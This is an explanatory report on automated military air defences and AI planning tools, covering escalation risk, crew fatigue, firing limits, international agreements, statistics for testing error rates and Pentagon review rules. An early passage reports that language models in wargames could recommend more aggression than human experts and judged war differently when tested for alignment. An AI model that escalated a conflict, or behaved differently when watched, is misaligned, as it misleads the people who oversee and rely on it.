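These experiments provide little evidence about the air defences now in service. Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx apply fixed rules to radar data within seconds, whereas the language models read a description of a crisis and took turns choosing moves. The experiments are more relevant to planning tools such as the Maven Smart System, which has used a language model to suggest targets.

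Even there, the results depend on how researchers describe the crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English, and it tests whether other languages produce more restraint. It also cites a comparison with national security experts, in which the models could be more aggressive and their answers changed significantly with the scenario. In that game, the script made a new weapon that could fire automatically misfire and cause Chinese casualties, so the game could test how players responded to such an accident but not how often one would happen. Models also judge war differently when researchers test them for alignment (whether they behave as people intend), according to *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

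A more direct test would connect the control software of two real defence systems in a simulation, give one a false track and count the automated responses. A force could do this with its own and its allies' systems, but it would have to guess how the enemy's software works.

### How automatic defence might calm a crisis

Automatic fire can also prevent escalation. A defence that stops an attack leaves the government with fewer deaths to avenge and more time to decide how to respond. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which said it and its allies had intercepted 99 percent of them. President Biden urged Israel to treat this as a victory. Israel still retaliated, but with a limited strike. Restraint would have been much harder if dozens of missiles had hit cities. However, a government that trusts its defences may feel freer to attack.

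The calming effect is strongest when the weapon fires only at incoming missiles and drones close to their target. Destroying a missile kills nobody on the other side, so the enemy has less reason to retaliate. For this reason, Fukuda worries less about such defences than about offensive systems, though he notes that the defences might shoot down an airliner by mistake. A system that also fires at the launcher, or at crewed aircraft, is more dangerous in a crisis, even if its owner calls it defensive.

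People can escalate too, especially when exhausted. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The crew were suffering from extreme heat and bad air, and had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Orlov said that others, including the senior officer Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. Heat would not have exhausted an automatic system, but if its rules had treated depth charges as an attack, persuasion could not have stopped it from firing.

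Scharre and Horowitz recognise part of this case. Machines lack fear and the urge to stick with a failing plan, and better intelligence software might help governments judge an enemy's strength and avoid wars caused by miscalculation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of crises between nuclear powers, also offers some reassurance. It concluded that ignorance of an enemy's algorithms raises the risk of escalation only once fighting has begun. But if a navy's automatic defences have just fired by mistake, that point may already have passed.

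### Limits on automatic fire

Commanders can limit where and when a weapon may fire by itself. Aegis crews already restrict automatic engagement to targets that meet preset conditions. The US directive on testing autonomous weapons requires forces to design them to stop or consult an operator if they cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area. A ship's commander might allow automatic fire only within 5 kilometres and only for the next hour. This would not protect the crew of a friendly jet that strayed inside the area, but it would prevent automatic fire from starting a fight at long range.

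A firing cap limits how many missiles a ship can fire before an officer must renew permission. If the cap were four for each of the two imaginary ships, the exchange would stop after eight launches, or 16 seconds at two seconds per launch. But if ten real missiles were on their way, the cap would leave six of them to other defences. Separate caps would reduce this problem by letting the ship use its interceptors freely against missiles about to hit it, while requiring approval for every shot at another ship or a piloted aircraft.

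A hold-fire command is useful only if it reaches the weapon. Designers can instead make a weapon's permission to fire lapse unless a commander keeps renewing it, so that the weapon stops firing when it loses contact. An enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link. That risk may be acceptable for a weapon that hunts ships far from home, but not for a ship's last defence against incoming missiles.

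The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes adapting financial-market circuit breakers to military AI. The five-second trading pause in 2010 worked because it applied to every trader. A force that paused alone would give its enemy five seconds to act unopposed, so both sides would have to agree to a military circuit breaker for it to work.

### Agreements between states

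Rival governments have agreed before to limit what their forces do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their ships. India and China agreed to restrict firearms along their disputed border, and in the clashes of 2020 their soldiers mostly fought without them. Scharre and Horowitz think the restriction probably reduced deaths. They suggest similar rules for autonomous weapons, such as areas where neither side may send them and markings that show how much a machine can do by itself.

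An agreement on software settings would be much harder to check than one on guns, because a soldier can see whether the man opposite is carrying a rifle but not whether a ship's missiles are in automatic mode. An agreement to keep weapons out of an area is easier to check, because radar and satellites can detect many of them.

The clearest agreements so far concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. A false warning could still mislead the people who decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear forces if they are confident they could strike back after an attack. A government with that confidence can take time to check a warning before responding.

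According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, President Trump and Xi went further in November 2026 and agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that AI should remain under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Bessent's wording also leaves out the most likely starting point for escalation, a single automatic shot by a ship's defences, because that is hardly a major operation.

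Wider UN talks have moved slowly. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that plan, and decisions require consensus, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports.

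The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to a White House fact sheet cited in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They have not yet agreed what counts as a reportable incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mainly expected the channel to cover accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer network or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One added that any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

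Such a channel could not interrupt an exchange of fire that lasts seconds, but it could help afterwards, when people are deciding whether to order a larger attack. The side that fired first could explain that its system had made a mistake. The other side would have to decide whether to believe it, since a deliberate attacker might say the same. Sharing the radar recordings would make the explanation more convincing but would also reveal how the defences work.

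## How to test whether errors have fallen

Commanders who want to use automatic fire and governments that want to restrict it both need to know how often it goes wrong. Often they hear instead that a new system has relieved tired operators, which can be true even if errors have not fallen. Commanders, auditors and legislators should ask for a count of errors and for the counting rules the testers wrote down before testing.

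### What to count

Testers should report misses as a share of real threats, and wrong engagements as a share of the friendly and civilian objects that the system could have attacked. They should also report both errors per watch hour, because the shares and the hourly rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a crew handles 100 tracks an hour with 2 errors, and a new system raises this to 300 tracks an hour with 3 errors. Errors per track have halved, but errors per hour have risen by 50%.

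Counting errors per real object is safer than counting them per track. The upgraded SLQ-32 receiver sometimes created several tracks from one emitter, which would lower its errors per track even if it made just as many errors. Nobody on a real watch knows what everyone has missed, so testers need targets that carry their own recorders, or old sensor recordings in which analysts have since identified each object.

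Testers should also weight errors by the harm they do. In the invented figures below, a commander treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a late report and a wrong engagement as 100 times as bad.

| Per 1,000 watch hours | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reports | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Misses | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong engagements | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| All errors | | 50 | 29 |
| Weighted harm | | 320 | 440 |

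The seller can truthfully say that errors fell by 42 percent, even though harm rose by 38 percent. The system would reduce harm only if a wrong engagement counted for less than twice as much as a miss. People will disagree about that weight, and one that suits a ship under missile attack may not suit a ship near an airport. Testers should therefore fix the weights in advance and publish the raw counts, so that a legislator who prefers other weights can recalculate the harm.

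Testers should also count near misses, such as a friendly jet that someone labelled hostile but relabelled in time, or a launch that an operator aborted. If a fleet makes 50 wrong labels for every wrong shot, counting labels gives testers 50 times as many events to study. But that ratio depends on people correcting the other 49. When a system fires automatically, there may be nobody to correct them, so testers have to record what each wrong label led to. Crews must also be able to report near misses without punishment, or the count will fall because people have stopped reporting.

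### A trial with rested and tired crews

The two sleep-loss experiments with aids left gaps, because the sonar operators never worked tired without cues and the Berlin students had an alarm for every fault. A better trial would test crews both rested and tired, and each time have them work unaided, with an aid, and as supervisors of the machine in automatic mode. The results might look like these invented ones.

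| | Misses, rested | Misses, tired | Wrong engagements per 10,000 friendly tracks, rested | The same, tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 12% | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Crew with an aid | 9% | 13% | 1 | 2 |
| Automatic mode, crew supervising | 10% | 11% | 5 | 6 |

Rest alone would have cut misses from 20 to 12 percent, with one wrong engagement instead of six. A seller could leave this out by comparing only tired crews working alone with tired crews in automatic mode, and say that the machine had nearly halved misses.

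The trial should include automatic mode even if the buyer promises not to use it. The US Army told its first Patriot units to leave automatic mode off, but later used it in two wars. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes unpublished US targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

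Another group of crews should get extra watchkeepers, paid for with the money the machine would have cost. If the system would cost $6 million a year for ten ships and a trained watchkeeper costs $150,000 a year, the same money would pay for 40 more watchkeepers, or four per ship. Crews could then work shorter spells at the screen and sleep more. Testers have to compare whole ships over a deployment, because experimenters can make people rest in a laboratory, but officers on a busy ship may put the extra sailors to work on maintenance. The budget for extra sailors should include training and bunks, and the budget for the machine should include technicians and updates.

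Threats should be about as rare as they are on a real watch, since frequent targets keep people alert. With one or two threats in a six-hour watch, collecting 200 threats takes 100 to 200 watches, so a realistic trial is expensive. Crews should go through the conditions in different random orders, so that practice does not hide the effect of fatigue. Wrist monitors can record how much each crew member has slept.

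At some point in the test, the machine should fail without warning, for instance by labelling a friendly jet as a missile or no longer showing one type of contact. Later it should shut down so that the crew has to finish the watch by hand. Hawley reports that after the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board asked for training and simulations with "unbriefed surprises". He also found that the Army had tested the equipment more rigorously than it had tested how crews managed the system.

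Each crew can be properly surprised only once, because people are on their guard afterwards. Suppose 3 of 10 rested crews and 6 of 10 tired ones follow the machine's first wrong label. Even if fatigue had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The trial therefore needs many crews, not a few crews working many watches. The people who score the recordings should not know which crews were tired.

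### Running the system without authority to act

Before any such trial, a force can connect the system to live sensors and record what it would have done. The system labels tracks and chooses targets but cannot fire, and the crew do not see its output.

This test is the easiest way to find rare wrong shots. If ten ships each track 1,000 friendly or civilian objects a day for 180 days, the system makes 1.8 million decisions about things it should not attack. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 180 wrong decisions to fire. Many of those objects will be the same airliners on the same routes, so the test will cover fewer than 1.8 million different situations.

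Misses are harder to count because a threat may escape both the crew and the system. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their formula gives a first estimate:

*Total contacts ≈ found by crew × found by system ÷ found by both*

If the crew find 80 contacts, the system finds 90 and 72 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two lists together contain 98 different contacts, so both missed about two. The formula assumes that contacts the crew miss are no harder than average for the system to find. Faint contacts are usually hard for both, so the number missed by both is probably higher.

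A silent test also cannot show how people behave once they rely on the system. The crew still do all their own watching during it, and may stop when the machine takes over. Good results at this stage justify a trial with crews, but not automatic fire.

### What a clean record proves

A seller may report that a system fired at nothing friendly in 300 trials. If its true rate of wrong shots is p, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the highest p that would still give a clean record 5 percent of the time:

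*Highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n*

| Trials with no wrong shot | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system with a true error rate of 1 percent would attack about ten of the next 1,000 friendly aircraft it met. Testers running 20 live trials a day would need more than four years to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

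A small sample is just as inconclusive when it contains errors. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, which is consistent with a long-run share of between about 2 and 52 percent. The Army was right to investigate two such serious errors, but nobody could use the 18 percent figure to tell whether a later version was better.

These calculations assume that trials are independent. If 10 crews each handle 30 tracks, and each crew's results tend to be alike, testers learn less from the 300 tracks than if a different crew had handled each one. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tracks per crew and r measures how alike a crew's results are. With r at 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones, and a record with no errors would rule out only error rates above roughly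 4 percent. The problem is more extreme with software. If a program always gives the same answer to the same recording, testers learn nothing more from 1,000 passes than from one.

Comparing two error rates also takes a lot of data. The table gives the number of observations needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that an error rate has halved.

| What halves | From | To | Number needed in each group |
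|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20% of threats | 10% | About 200 threats |
| Wrong labels | 5% of friendly tracks | 2.5% | About 900 tracks |
| Wrong shots | 0.1% of friendly tracks | 0.05% | About 47,000 tracks |

A trial with crews can measure misses and wrong labels. To measure wrong shots, a force has to rely on simulation and on running the system in the background without acting on its outputs. It also has to repeat much of this testing after a software update, because a clean record with one version doesn't show that the next will perform as well.

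### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force compared people with software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second and third experiments tested planning rather than keeping watch.

In the second, staff and software worked out how to strike a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a general as saying that people made three plans in about 16 minutes, that the software made ten in about eight seconds, and that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the general's measured account with the enthusiastic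 press release.

Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems, so the experiment covered only about 20 situations. The Air Force said that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent. At 70 percent, someone would have to find 1,800 invalid solutions among 6,000.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, that the best software in the third experiment made plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of them were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

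Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software to read. None of the tools was ready for use, and producing a plan is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a force can carry out.

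The Air Force scored the plans itself. Its account omits the number of plans, the scoring rules, the scorers' names and whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. The 97 percent could mean 33 plans out of 34, and the tool's true rate might then be as low as 85 percent. Picking the best performer also tends to overstate its true rate. Seven teams supplied tools, and if all seven had a true rate of 85 percent and made 34 plans each, the best would typically score about 93 percent by luck.

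The experiment is still good evidence that software can retain details that people forget under pressure. But it did not compare rested people with tired ones, and the published figures do not compare people using the software with people working alone. Henley says the Air Force planned another series for 2026. That series would be more useful if it also tested experienced planners at the end of a long shift, with and without the software, giving them the same reformatted material in both cases.

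### Who tests, and under what rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Forces must retest the system after software changes to make sure the changes have not weakened critical safety features, and must watch for new conditions that call for more testing. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service.

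Many of the systems most relevant to tired watchkeepers do not need that senior approval. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment. It also exempts non-lethal systems aimed at equipment, which seem to include automatic jammers. The testing rules still apply to these weapons. The directive does not cover software that is not a weapon, such as a program for screening images.

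The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. For a legislator, a bigger gap is that the directive requires forces to reduce unintended engagements only to "acceptable levels" and gives no number. It also doesn't require a comparison with a rested crew, so a system could pass without reducing errors. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that there is no agreed definition of the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that every such weapon must allow.

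The directive may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. It also ordered officials to draw up standard methods for testing AI in national security. The update was due in early September, so an auditor should check which version applied when a system passed its tests.

The Pentagon is also speeding up approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems calls for legal reviews of weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The memo also bars repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk, and allows interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. These details come from the memo's first version. The Pentagon had issued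 a corrected copy by 10 November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

The memo requires officials to treat delay as a risk, which is reasonable because soldiers can die while a working defence waits for approval. But it also requires officials to sign an explanation when they reject a request. An auditor could ask for an equally detailed explanation of each approval, including how many trials support the judgement of "low risk".

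A legal review is no substitute for an error trial, because a weapon can be lawful and still make more mistakes than the crew it replaces. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to decide whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

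NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for testing each AI system in well-defined uses throughout its life. The American principles use nearly the same words. NATO leaves much of the testing to its members, so an ally that borrows another's system should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

It also matters who runs the tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, published the faults in the SLQ-32 upgrade, which the maker had little reason to publicize. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E's staff cut from 94 people to 46. He has since announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which will try out systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational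 testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Having users do the testing might reveal faults sooner. But a command whose purpose is to expand autonomous weapons would also judge whether they work, so outsiders should be able to see its raw results.

### Questions to ask

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Which errors did you count, and out of how many chances? | A single accuracy figure, or hours of work saved |
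| How many wrong engagements did the system add? | "None", without the number of friendly tracks |
| What did you compare it with? | Only an exhausted or untrained crew |
| What would the same money achieve in extra crew and sleep? | Nobody has worked it out |
| How long were the watches, and how rare were the threats? | A short demonstration with frequent targets |
| What did tired crews do when the machine failed without warning? | The testers announced the failure, or the crews had slept |
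| How did crews perform after the machine shut down? | The trial ended while it was still working |
| How many different situations did you test? | Thousands of runs of a few scenarios |
| What is the highest rate of wrong shots that your results allow? | "Zero" |
| Who scored the results, and what did they know? | The seller, who knew which results were its own |
| What has changed since the test? | New software, a new region or a new enemy, but old results |
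| Which faults did you find, and do crews train for them? | The faults are in a report that crews have not seen |
| What result would make you switch the system off? | Nobody has set one |
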